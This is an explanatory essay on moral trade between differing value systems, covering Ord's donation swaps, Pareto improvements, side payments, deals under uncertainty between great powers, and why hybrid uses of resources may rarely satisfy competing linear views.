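# Why value systems fail to reach mutually beneficial agreements: moral trade, minority values, threats and conflicts over resources

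## What moral trade is and what a good settlement must achieve

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that each regards as an improvement by their own standards. Two children who prefer each other's packed lunches can swap and both be happier. Similarly, two adults who disagree about animals, guns or poverty can sometimes make a trade that both think improves the world, without either having to change the other's mind. Ord (2015) named the idea in *Moral Trade* and defined it as trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible.

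The possible gains look large. Charities with opposed missions spend billions of dollars a year, much of it cancelling out the other side's work, and Ord was struck by how little trade over moral differences takes place. Bargains between value systems can fail because no deal exists that both sides prefer to the status quo, or because one exists and nobody makes it. They can also fail when the weaker side gets almost nothing from a deal, or when one side gets its way by threatening to do things the other abhors.

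### Two cases

In the first of Ord's examples, Victoria and Paul are close friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the modern meat industry. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He likes plenty of vegetarian food but usually eats meat because it is slightly less trouble. He is a contractualist (roughly, someone who grounds morality in principles that people could agree on), and so thinks animals have no moral weight. Victoria is frustrated that he won't make such a small sacrifice, and he is frustrated that she doesn't give seriously to charity. They agree that he will become a vegetarian in return for her giving 1 per cent of her income to fight global poverty. Either can end the arrangement at any time. Because they trust each other, they just ask once a year how the other is keeping up.

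Paul would not give up meat for the sake of animals, but he thinks being vegetarian is well worth the inconvenience because it leads Victoria to give several hundred dollars a year to poor people. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and used to give about $100 a year, but she would not have given 1 per cent of her income for that cause alone. She gives it because a second vegetarian roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

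Their views were fairly compatible, since Paul was neutral about animals. Rebecca and Christopher, coworkers at a technology start-up, hold directly opposing views. Congress is debating a gun control bill. Rebecca believes in a right to bear arms and plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes the bill. Christopher denies that there is such a right, worries about the harm that guns do, and plans to give $1,000 to a charity that supports the bill. An onlooker points out that they are in a zero-sum contest and could both give to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both support, instead. Each would still rather spend their own $1,000 on the fight over the bill. But each also prefers $2,000 for Oxfam to $1,000 for the bill and $1,000 against it, so they make the deal.

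The deal can work even if the two donors planned to give different amounts or disagree about whose campaign is more effective. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, and the two campaigns were equally effective, each donor could redirect $1,000 to Oxfam and he could still give his other $9,000 to gun control. Now suppose each donor thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the pair of $1,000 gifts to the campaigns as worth a net $500 to their own cause. Giving the $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. The threshold is never higher than a half, because even someone who thought the opposing campaign achieved nothing would be comparing $1,000 for their own campaign with $2,000 for Oxfam.

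### Value systems, utilities, defaults and Pareto improvements

A value system, or *view* for short, is a person's or group's ranking of outcomes by how good they are. Paul's view, for instance, ranks an outcome in which he eats vegetables and poor people get a few hundred dollars above one in which he eats meat and they don't. A *utility* is a number that expresses how good an outcome is on a given view. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that on Rebecca's view $1,000 for gun rights adds 10 to an outcome's utility, $1,000 for gun control subtracts 10, and $1,000 for Oxfam adds 4. On Christopher's view, the same amount for gun rights subtracts 10, for gun control adds 10, and for Oxfam adds 4.

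| Where the two gifts go | Utility on Rebecca's view | Utility on Christopher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Each to the giver's own campaign | 0 | 0 |
| Both to Oxfam | 8 | 8 |
| Rebecca's to gun rights, Christopher's to Oxfam | 14 | −6 |
| Rebecca's to Oxfam, Christopher's to gun control | −6 | 14 |

The top row is the *default*, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement (bargaining theory calls it the disagreement point). Sending both gifts to Oxfam is a *Pareto improvement* on the default, meaning that it is better on at least one view and worse on none. An option is *Pareto optimal* if no Pareto improvement on it is available. Every row except the default is Pareto optimal, including the two lopsided ones, so Pareto optimality is a rather weak recommendation. The parties would not agree to either lopsided row, because whoever stood to get −6 would refuse and go back to the default's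 0. The lopsided rows also show why trust between traders matters, since each trader would score 14 by secretly breaking the deal while the other kept it.

The zero point and unit size of these numbers have no meaning in Ord's analysis, so the two 8s do not show that Rebecca and Christopher gain equally. Some moral theories treat certain outcomes as incomparable, so they cannot be represented by such numbers. Others include rules about conduct as well as a ranking of outcomes. A deontologist, who thinks that some acts are wrong even when they lead to good results, may refuse any bargain that requires lying, however good its terms. Ord replies that such refusals reduce the options but still leave plenty to trade. None of the deals described so far requires anyone to break such a rule.

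### Pure trades, mixed trades and disputed cases

Ord calls a moral trade *pure* when both parties regard the result as morally better, and *mixed* otherwise. Rebecca and Christopher's deal is the clearest example of a pure trade, because what each of them gains is moral. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because the stranger would be doing it for the money. Her deal with Paul is pure even though each of them bears a small personal cost, because both think the result is morally better.

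Ord's definition excludes some exchanges that improve the world on both parties' views. Two charity directors might swap a car for a website redesign, and both might think the swap did good. Ord's definition excludes this swap because it depended on the directors' different resource needs and would have worked just as well if they had agreed about everything in ethics. The EA Forum's *Moral trade* topic page gives a looser definition, which covers any agreement between people with different moral views that aims at outcomes better from everyone's perspective. It would include this swap if the directors happened to differ morally.

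*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025), an early draft by a political scientist at Oxford, defines moral trade more narrowly. In ordinary trade, differences are welcome, so someone who loves blueberries is lucky to have a neighbour who prefers raspberries. In moral trade, Pelc argues, each party thinks the other is wrong and would rather that the other shared their beliefs. He gives the example of two colleagues, one Jewish and one Christian, who swap shifts so that the first works at Christmas and the second on Shabbat. Each can honour their own holy days and doesn't mind what the other does on those days, so Pelc considers this conventional trade with a moral flavour. It seems to qualify as moral trade under Ord's definition, which includes differences between duties that bind only the person who has them.

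The wider definition is more useful for someone drawing up a settlement because it includes the shift swap, which leaves both colleagues better off by their own moral standards even though neither wants to convert the other. But if Pelc is right, we should expect a trade to be second best for everyone in it. Victoria would rather that Paul came to care about animals, which no arrangement about donations will achieve.

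### Whether a deal exists, whether anyone makes it, and what it leaves each side

People can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both sides, and even if they reach one, it can still leave one side badly off. Whether people reach an agreement and how well each side fares under it are separate questions that need different evidence.

A mutually beneficial deal exists if some option is better for every side than what would happen without an agreement. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, competing for control with animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in those ecosystems even at the expense of most wildlife habitat. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and the odds are even, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists could agree to remove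 only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least (insects, say, where the large animals don't depend on them), and to keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that this might be worth about 60 to each side, in which case both would do better with the certain deal than by fighting.

That arithmetic doesn't show that the two sides will agree to a deal. In 2008 Ord suggested that opposed charities take some of the funds that would cancel out and give them to a cause both accept, and Tomasik offered some guesses about why this hadn't caught on. Each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, or want to appear that confident. The less effective side may not want to accept a ratio other than one to one, because that would mean admitting it is less effective. Planned Parenthood provides services as well as lobbying, so a pro-life group's work doesn't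 exactly cancel its own. And some donors may give to show which side they are on, which they could no longer do with money redirected by an agreement, even if the policy outcome stayed the same.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-run future, distinguishes between how much a view gains through trade and how good the world is on that view afterwards. The two can differ greatly. One way to measure the gain, mentioned in a footnote, is to ask how many extra resources a group would have needed to do equally well without the trade. Victoria did very well by that measure, even though the meat industry carries on almost exactly as before.

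The gap widens when the parties are unequal. If we change Tomasik's odds so that the ecologists would win 95 times in 100, the default is worth 95 on their view and 5 on the welfarists'. Both sides would sign a compromise worth 97 and 8, since it is a Pareto improvement. The welfarists would be 60 per cent better off, but would still have only 8 out of a possible 100. Tomasik accepts that compromise gives those with more power more of what they want, and he sees no way around it. Whether 8 is an acceptable result depends partly on whether 95 to 5 was a fair place to start. Checking for Pareto improvements cannot answer that question, which has to be addressed in choosing a bargaining rule.

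Ord acknowledges that a trade can make things better according to both parties' views but worse according to an outsider's. He thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade enough, especially since many trades will also please outsiders. That seems a reasonable hope for thousands of small private bargains, but less so when two powerful groups are dividing up something that a weaker group also wants.

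### Three views and 100 units

The example of two friends and a charity is too simple to show most of these difficulties, so here is a slightly larger one. Three groups own 100 units of resources between them, 1 near home and 99 far away. The Local group cares only about what happens to the home unit. The Bliss group wants as much blissful experience as possible, and the Wisdom group wants as much wisdom as possible. Bliss and Wisdom are *linear* views, on which each further unit adds as much value as the last, and neither group minds where its units are. Local is a *satiable* view, which a small amount of resources can almost fully satisfy. The Local group owns 60 per cent of every unit, the Bliss group 24 per cent and the Wisdom group 16 per cent.

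| View | Share of every unit | Holding of the home unit | Holding of the 99 distant units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 60% | 0.60 | 59.40 |
| Bliss | 24% | 0.24 | 23.76 |
| Wisdom | 16% | 0.16 | 15.84 |

The numbers are arbitrary, but the elements of the example come from the literature. In one essay, Forethought imagines one group content with a good society in the Milky Way and another that would like to use all the other reachable galaxies. The same essay also pairs people who care about bliss with people who care mainly about wisdom. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* has a closely related model, in which "easygoers" are satisfied with the Milky Way, while two rarer groups have linear views and cannot both get what they want from the same resources. The units could also be hectares of land or millions of dollars, so long as one group cares about a small part of the total and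 the others care about all of it.

By default, each group uses what it holds for its own purposes. Local then has 0.6 of the one unit it cares about, plus more than half of everything else, which it has no use for. We can't tell from the holdings alone whether a single use of resources could satisfy both Bliss and Wisdom, because that depends on what bliss and wisdom require.

Anyone drawing up or judging a settlement among these groups must first find the possible gains, then test whether the views compete for the same resources, and look for goods that many people value a little and could pay for together. They must then choose a bargaining rule and a starting point, protect minorities from being outvoted, and defend against threats. Finally, they must find out whether people will accept such a trade, and make it honest and enforceable.

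## Finding the possible gains from trade

Finding out whether a deal exists starts with listing everything the parties could do, separately or together, and scoring each option, including the default, on each view. A deal exists if some option scores at least as high as the default on every view and higher on at least one. The last step is to keep only the deals that are Pareto optimal.

Ord draws this as a graph, with one party's view on each axis. Acceptable deals lie above the default and to its right, and the distance along each axis shows how much that party would gain. The options cluster along a rising diagonal if the two views are similar and along a falling one if they are opposed, in which case fewer options are better than the default for both parties.

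Most of the work is in making the list. Until Oxfam was on theirs, Rebecca and Christopher had no gain to find.

### When no single option beats the default

Sometimes nothing on the list passes the test. In Ord's example, two people are deciding how to spend a Sunday afternoon. By default each works alone on a project that reflects their own moral view. They would achieve much more by working together, but each thinks that joining the other's project would be slightly worse than carrying on alone. Call them Ruth and Sam, and suppose they score the options like this:

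| Option | Utility on Ruth's view | Utility on Sam's view |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone (default) | 4 | 4 |
| Both work on Ruth's project | 10 | 3 |
| Both work on Sam's project | 3 | 10 |

Sam would refuse the second row and Ruth would refuse the third. If they face the same choice every week, Ord suggests they take turns, so that each averages 6.5 a week.

If this is their only Sunday together, they can toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, which gives each of them an expected 6.5. A biased coin can also work. If Ruth's project has a chance *p* of winning, she expects 3 + 7*p* and Sam expects 10 − 7*p*. Both expect more than 4 as long as *p* is between one seventh and six sevenths.

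They could also use a side payment. Both work on Ruth's project, and in return she redirects some of her charitable giving to a charity that Sam prefers. (Ord makes the payment a donation so that the trade stays purely moral.) Suppose each $100 she redirects subtracts 1 on her view and adds 2 on his. If she redirects $200, she ends up with 8 and he with 7, so both do better than with the coin.

Ord notes that side payments will beat lotteries in a case like this unless the value of extra donations changes sharply as the sums grow. Changing the lottery's odds transfers utility from Ruth to Sam one for one, whereas her donations give him two units for each one she loses. If her donations had instead taken two units from her for each one they gave him, Ruth and Sam could have worked on his project and had him pay her. The lottery does equally well only if the two rates are the same.

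These remedies require more of the parties than the original test did. Ruth and Sam only need to rank two options to see that one is better on both views. To judge a coin toss, they also need to know how much better one outcome is than another, which some moral theories don't specify. The loser of the toss also has to go through with an afternoon worth 3 when working alone would have been worth 4.

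### Differences that make trade possible

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists differences between groups that could make trade worthwhile even in a very rich and technologically advanced society. The groups may want different natural resources. For instance, one might want star systems with rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. They may also care about different locations. One group might value our solar system above distant galaxies, while another is indifferent between them.

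Groups may also differ in how much they mind waiting. Suppose two groups each have 10 units of resources now and will get 10 more later. The patient group values all units equally, while the impatient group values later units half as much as present ones. Without a trade, the patient group values its holdings at 20 and the impatient group values its own at 15. If the patient group trades 7 of its present units for all 10 of the other group's later units, these values rise to 23 and 17.

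The last difference on the list is in attitudes to risk. Even an advanced society might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a group that doesn't mind gambling could take on claims to such galaxies that a cautious group would rather not hold. Today people such as investors also trade because they have different expectations about the future. Forethought thinks these differences might matter less if everyone had superintelligent advice.

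A group with an unusual preference can gain a lot from such differences without being rich or numerous. Forethought imagines a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Some museums and sentimental owners won't sell, but he might buy most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money.

### The Local group's trade

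The Local group has no use for its 59.4 distant units, while Bliss and Wisdom would swap their 0.4 of the home unit for the same amount of resources anywhere else.

So the Local group can offer all its distant units for the 0.4 of the home unit it lacks. The trade takes its share of the home unit from 0.6 to 1 and gives Bliss and Wisdom all 99 distant units. If they divide these 60:40, in proportion to what they owned before, Bliss goes from 24 units to 59.4 and Wisdom from 16 to 39.6, almost two and a half times what each started with.

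The Local group could give much less. Bliss and Wisdom are giving up 0.4 of a unit, so they break even if they get 0.4 of a distant unit in return. The most the Local group can give is the 59.4 it owns. Every amount in that range is a Pareto improvement on the default.

| Price in distant units | Local's holding of the home unit | Bliss's total | Wisdom's total | Distant units Local keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
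| No trade | 0.6 | 24.00 | 16.00 | 59.4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 24.00 | 16.00 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 29.76 | 19.84 | 49.4 |
| 30 | 1 | 41.76 | 27.84 | 29.4 |
| 59.4 | 1 | 59.40 | 39.60 | 0 |

On the Local view, the group does equally well however many distant units it gives up, and any it keeps are wasted, so strictly only the bottom row is Pareto optimal. But if the group found even a slight use for distant units, it would want to give up only 0.4 while the others held out for 59.4. It also needs a deal with both Bliss and Wisdom, and whichever agrees second could demand most of what the group offers. The procedure for finding gains shows that a deal exists and how wide the range is, but the parties must still choose a point within it.

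### Sharing the pie before anyone knows who will win it

Some gains exist only while the outcome is uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the years before a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would speed up technological progress so much that control of most future resources might be settled quickly. The essay covers deals made under uncertainty about who will get the larger share of resources, how large the total will be, and which moral or theoretical claims are true. The parties can benefit from these deals even if they agree about the odds.

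Its main example of sharing the pie is a deal between two great powers, such as the US and China. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both powers have *logarithmic* utility, so they value every tenfold increase in resources equally, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

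With base-10 logarithms, winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0. The gamble therefore has an expected utility of 2, which is also the utility of 100 guaranteed units. Each power should accept any guaranteed amount over 100 units, and an equal split would give it 5,000. The two minimums add up to 200, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 units to bargain over.

The surplus shrinks as the odds become more lopsided:

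| Stronger power's chance of winning | Fewest units it would accept | Fewest units the weaker power would accept | Surplus as a share of all resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

Both sides would accept an equal split unless one side's chance of winning exceeds about 92 per cent. Above that, they can still make a deal, but it becomes more unequal as that chance rises.

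The same pattern gives the powers a reason to agree soon. If the odds start even, news that raises either side's chances to 90 per cent cuts the surplus from 98 per cent to about 60. More generally, a shift in the odds away from even lowers the surplus by more than an equal shift back towards even raises it, so both sides should expect the surplus to shrink on average as they learn more. If they have already fixed how to divide the surplus, the stronger power may still prefer to wait, but the weaker one can offer it enough of today's larger surplus to make agreeing now the better choice.

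All this assumes that the two powers agree about the odds. If each believes it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 3,981 of the 10,000 units, and a deal is still possible. At 95 per cent, their minimum demands add up to more than 12,600 units, and no split will satisfy both. Rivals may well be this confident, and Tomasik suspected something similar of opposed charities.

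The gain also depends on the powers caring less and less about each additional unit. If both have linear utility, the gamble is worth an average of 5,000.5 units to each, compared with 5,000 from an equal split. (The extra half unit arises because the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser still keeps 1.) Neither then has a reason to agree to the split, unless fighting would destroy something they value.

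Parties whose returns increase with scale would prefer to gamble. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If *M* is all the available matter, a guaranteed half would be worth *M*²/4 to this person, and an even chance of getting all of it would be worth *M*²/2 on average. He thinks such agents are rare, but they would turn down an equal split even if fighting for everything involved some losses.

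### When there is much more to share

Whether utility is logarithmic or linear also matters when the total is growing. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler considers two actors who each start with half of everything. If the total grows by 50 per cent, an actor has a strong incentive to grab 90 per cent instead of accepting half. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split makes each actor 1,000 times richer. Grabbing 90 per cent would make one of them 1,800 times richer, which Drexler considers a small improvement by comparison and hardly worth a conflict.

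One problem for this argument is that, on a logarithmic scale, going from 50 per cent of the total to 90 per cent adds the same utility however large the total is. Drexler acknowledges this in a footnote, but replies that most people would be far keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, so a fixed logarithmic scale doesn't fully capture how people see their options from where they start.

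But the argument also works on a fixed scale if grabbing is risky. Suppose that an actor who tries for 90 per cent and fails is left with only what it had at the start. The attempt is better than an equal split only if its chance of success is above these levels:

| Utility | Total grows by 50% | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29% | 56% |
| Logarithmic | 41% | 92% |

With thousandfold growth, an actor with logarithmic utility would try to win only if it were almost sure of succeeding, whereas an actor with linear utility would try at slightly better than even odds. So Drexler's optimism seems justified for actors with logarithmic utility, but much less so for those with linear utility.

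Unfortunately, growth may turn the first kind into the second. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very rich people will already have satisfied the wants that take only a modest amount of money. They might spend most of the rest on things they never get enough of, such as other people's happiness or galaxies with their name on them. Drexler himself notes that a desire for power over others would remain a problem however abundant resources were.

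### Betting on the size of the pie and on moral questions

A party with linear utility can still gain from uncertainty by trading with a more cautious one. In an example from Forethought's 2026 essay, Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility. Depending on the total resources available, they will either each get 100 units or each get 10, with equal probability. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if they each get 100, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if they each get 10.

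| | Annie, big pie | Annie, small pie | Bob, big pie | Bob, small pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the deal | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| With the deal | 130 | 2 | 70 | 18 |

Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's average falls to 44, but he faces less risk. He valued his original prospects as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and he values his new ones as much as a guaranteed 35.5. A farmer makes much the same trade when he sells wheat in advance to a speculator at a fixed price.

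A stranger kind of deal depends on which moral view turns out to be correct. Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources, and there is a 10 per cent chance that totalism is correct. Totalism is roughly the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. Ava thinks that resources would do 100 times as much good if totalism were correct, while Ben values them equally either way. So he promises her all 50 of his units if totalism is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and the expected good on Ava's view rises from 545 to about 1,040.

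Ava's gain is about twofold, and it could not be much larger however strongly she felt, because Ben has only 50 units to sell. In a market with many people like Ben, she could multiply her resources in the 10 per cent case by up to about ten. That limit depends on how unlikely the case is, so it would be the same if she thought the stakes were a million times higher instead of 100 times.

Someone also has to decide who has won. Forethought suggests that Ava and Ben could agree on a question and a date to put it to a future AI model they both trust, and cancel the deal if the model reaches no verdict. But they would have to agree now on which model to trust and how to word the question, which may be nearly as hard as agreeing about totalism.

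### Binding people before they have reflected

The main objection to early deals is that people would give up enormous resources before they understood what those resources were worth. They might later see that the deal was a mistake even given the odds at the time, which is worse than regretting insurance only because nothing went wrong. For example, someone might sell their claim to a share of the stars because they couldn't imagine wanting more than they already had. If human labour no longer paid, they could not earn that share back.

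Forethought cites the precedent of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

Its proposed safeguards include testing whether people understand a deal before they can sign it, and letting a court or an agreed AI model cancel a deal if someone badly misjudged it given what they could have known. Society could also restrict what people do with the resources they win, or cap how much they can stake, perhaps at 10 per cent of their eventual claim.

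The cap looks like the most robust of these, because nobody has to judge anyone else's wisdom. In some cases it would also sacrifice little of the possible gain. Suppose the two great powers agreed only that the winner would give the loser 10 per cent of the 10,000 units. The winner would have 9,000 and the loser 1,001. With logarithmic utility and even odds, this deal is worth about 3,000 guaranteed units to each, compared with 100 under no deal and 5,000 under an equal split. A cap would cut Ava and Ben's gains more, because their utilities are linear. If each could stake only a tenth as much, each would gain only a tenth as much.

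A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a LessWrong summary of the essay, questioned whether early deals are necessary, since some agents might reflect later and compensate the losers anyway, as if everyone had bought insurance beforehand. The reader accepted early agreements as long as the results of such reflection could override them. This would avoid binding anyone too soon, but it relies on the winner choosing to share when nothing forces it to. A power that doubts its rival would share has good reason to want a signed agreement, provided the two can enforce it.

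Forethought would allow the most promising deals, but only gradually. It considers deals that stake resources people already have safer than deals that commit large shares of future income or political influence. It is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between great powers, but thinks this would also be the hardest to arrange.

### Ordinary values nearby, exotic values far away

*Stratified Utopia*, another essay from LessWrong, in effect proposes the Local group's trade for humanity as a whole. Most people have ordinary values, such as raising children and going to parties, which need only modest resources close to home. Some also have what the essay calls exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, for which more resources are always better and location doesn't matter. The essay proposes using Earth and its surroundings for ordinary values and distant galaxies for exotic ones.

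In one example of the gains from trade, two sides prefer different kinds of resource, and each cares 100 times as much about its preferred kind as about the other. If they split everything equally, each scores 50.5 out of a possible 101. If each takes all of its preferred kind, both score 100.

The author thinks this outcome is desirable but has only about a 5 per cent chance of happening, which comes from multiplying rough guesses about four premises:

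| Premise | Author's probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% |
| Ordinary and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% |
| They still want different resources when the division takes place | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

To support the first premise, the author argues that processes as different as markets, bargaining, an autocrat with both kinds of values, and even war would produce roughly the same division. War is the least convincing example. The author reasons that each side would use up its strength defending what it cared about most, but a side that won outright could take everything, and one commenter expected that it would.

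The second premise is stronger than it needs to be, at least if people can own and trade resources. In the three-group example, suppose that the Local group owned only 1 per cent of every unit, which is far from comparable influence. It would have 0.01 of the home unit and distant holdings adding up to 0.99 of a unit. If the sellers accepted their lowest price, which is one for one, it could trade all its distant holdings for the rest of the home unit. The sellers might hold out for more, and a tiny group would do much worse in a war or a majority vote. Still, dropping the premise altogether would double the original estimate to about 10 per cent.

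Whether the division would last depends on whether agreements can bind people for millions of years, and on whether territory is easier to defend than to capture. The author is most pessimistic about this, which seems right, since people on Earth might come to want the galaxies their ancestors gave away and might be able to take them. Dividing up space at least avoids one problem with dividing up time. If ordinary values had the whole universe for a million years and exotic values had it next, someone would have to evict the people living there when the million years ended.

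The remaining premise is that the two sides will keep wanting different things. Some ordinary values seem firmly attached to particular places, such as Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges. The author also reports that the part of them that enjoys weekend parties would not care if the universe were ten times larger. But people who want only to be richer than their neighbours might tell AI systems to make as much money as possible, and those systems would then compete for distant galaxies too. Long reflection might also change what people with ordinary values want.

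A commenter raised the more basic difficulty that one person may see wild nature as a hell of suffering, while another would find life in a fully managed environment torture. The author replied that people with the first view usually care about the total amount of suffering everywhere, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. That may be true of most of them, but the author had no good answer for someone who cared only about freeing Earth from suffering.

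The author also conceded that contested holy places don't fit the scheme. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone demolished the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Similarly, if two Local groups wanted incompatible things done with the home unit, neither could persuade the other to give way by offering distant units.

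## When views compete for the same resources

If the Local group gives up all its distant units, the Bliss group ends up with 59.4 units and the Wisdom group with 39.6. Bliss and Wisdom then can't make any trade with each other that benefits both. The Local group could trade because it cared where its units were, whereas the other two groups value every unit equally. A one-for-one swap between Bliss and Wisdom changes nothing, and any other exchange rate leaves one group with fewer units. For example, if Bliss hands over ten units and gets eleven back, it gains a unit and Wisdom loses one.

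Linear views can still trade if they prefer different kinds of resources or differ in how much weight they give future value. But Forethought considers mutual gains especially unlikely between linear views that weigh future value the same as present value. If neither side cares which resources it owns, they can only trade changes in how they use them.

### Different best uses

Without cooperation, the Bliss group would fill its units with blissful beings and the Wisdom group would fill its own with wise ones. Neither group would object to what the other produces or see any value in it. Both might do better by creating beings who were very blissful and very wise. Such beings would be a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources that scores well on two or more views. Forethought calls two views *resource-compatible* if the same resources could satisfy both almost fully, even if the best use on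 one view is mostly worthless on the other.

Suppose both groups value a unit spent on the hybrid at the same fraction *h* of a unit spent on their own best use. If each group spends *k* units separately on its best use, it gets a value of *k*. If they pool their units and spend all 2*k* on the hybrid, each gets 2*hk*, which is more than *k* only if *h* is greater than 1/2. Since *h* can't be more than 1, pooling can at most double the value of what each group puts in.

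The Wisdom group could pool all 39.6 of its units, and the Bliss group could match that and keep 19.8 for pure bliss.

| Value of *h* | Value of the 79.2 pooled units on each view | Bliss's total | Wisdom's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | – | 59.40 | 39.60 |
| 0.4 | 31.68 | 51.48 | 31.68 |
| 0.5 | 39.60 | 59.40 | 39.60 |
| 0.7 | 55.44 | 75.24 | 55.44 |
| 1 | 79.20 | 99.00 | 79.20 |

At 0.7, the Bliss group gains 27 per cent and the Wisdom group gains 40 per cent. At 0.4, both groups lose, so they should keep their units apart.

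The hybrid can also score differently on the two views. Suppose it has 90 per cent of the best possible bliss but only 20 per cent of the best possible wisdom. If the groups contributed equally, the Wisdom group would lose. But if the Bliss group contributes 85 per cent of the pool and the Wisdom group 15 per cent, both gain. Some split of the contributions will benefit both groups whenever the two fractions add up to more than 1.

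Tomasik imagined a compromise between deep ecologists and animal welfarists that is worth 60 per cent of outright victory to each. It passes the same test, because the two fractions add up to 1.2. He draws the possible outcomes as a curve from total victory for one side to total victory for the other. On the straight line between those two points, the fractions add up to exactly 1, so there are gains from compromise where the curve rises above the line.

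### Why good hybrids may be rare

If *n* groups each pool *k* units, each group gets *nhk*. The threshold falls to 1/*n*, and the largest possible gain rises to *n*-fold. A hundred groups could all double their value with a hybrid that scored just 2 per cent on each view. But to gain a hundredfold, according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, they would need something nearly optimal on a hundred views at once, which probably doesn't exist in most cases. (Forethought expects large groups with linear views to gain more by paying together for something they all already value a little.)

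How good a hybrid use of a resource the parties can find depends on how much better its best uses are than the rest. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, a short online essay, considers choosing between projects for wild animals that are each scored for popularity and effectiveness. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, compromises such as sterilising stray dogs look good. If both are lognormal, so that a few projects score many times higher than the others, it is better to pick one scale and choose the project that scores highest on it. If one is normal and the other lognormal, the trade-off is close to a straight line and it isn't clear whether to compromise.

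A rough calculation shows why the tails matter so much. Suppose a unit of resources has a million possible uses, and a use's score on one view is unrelated to its score on any other. Each view's best use is then one in a million, but only about one use will be in the top thousandth on two views at once. With three views, only about one use will be in the top hundredth on all of them.

| Number of views | Hybrid's rank on each view | *h* needed | *h* with bell curves | *h* with lognormal scores |
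|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Top 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 65% | 19% |
| 3 | Top 1 in 100 | 33% | 49% | 9% |
| 6 | Top 1 in 10 | 17% | 27% | 3% |

(The bell-curve column counts an average use as worth zero. In the lognormal column, each extra standard deviation multiplies value by about 2.7.)

When scores follow a bell curve, the hybrid beats the threshold every time, but the gain is only about 30 per cent for two views and 60 per cent for six. When scores are lognormal, it always falls far short of the threshold. More options don't help much. With a trillion possible uses, the two-view hybrid would score 68 per cent with bell-curve scores and just 10 per cent with lognormal ones. Real views are often related, which makes good hybrids easier to find than in these cases.

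MacAskill (2025) gives several reasons to expect fat tails in *Better Futures*. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have them. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, although MacAskill doubts Russell meant this literally. In a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

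That evidence is rather indirect, since intensity isn't the same as value and none of it measures value per unit of resources. MacAskill's better argument is that the range of things future people could make is astronomically large. The best use of resources on one view might be a planet that lasts for ages, while on another it might be a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. It is hard to imagine a compromise that achieves more than half of the possible value on both views.

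### Two deities and other small differences

Views that seem similar can be among the hardest to reconcile. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about spiritual worship but worship different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Claudia probably has more to gain from trading with either of them than they have from trading with each other. Annie could worship in a forest that Claudia wants to preserve, but Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both deities in the same act. If they shared a temple and split the hours equally, *h* would be a half for each, which is no better than each having a smaller temple. Sharing would be worse if either thought the other's services defiled the building.

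Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences". The problem arises when two people want the same resources for the same general purpose, and each regards the other's version of it as nearly worthless. Not every small difference has this effect. For example, Pelc's Jewish and Christian colleagues could swap shifts because their holy days fell at different times.

Even people who agree on a whole moral theory could compete for the same resources. Two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest total happiness, might disagree about which experiences are best and what size and type of brain produces them most efficiently. If the best experiences are far better than the rest, each might think the other's plan would waste most of the universe's resources.

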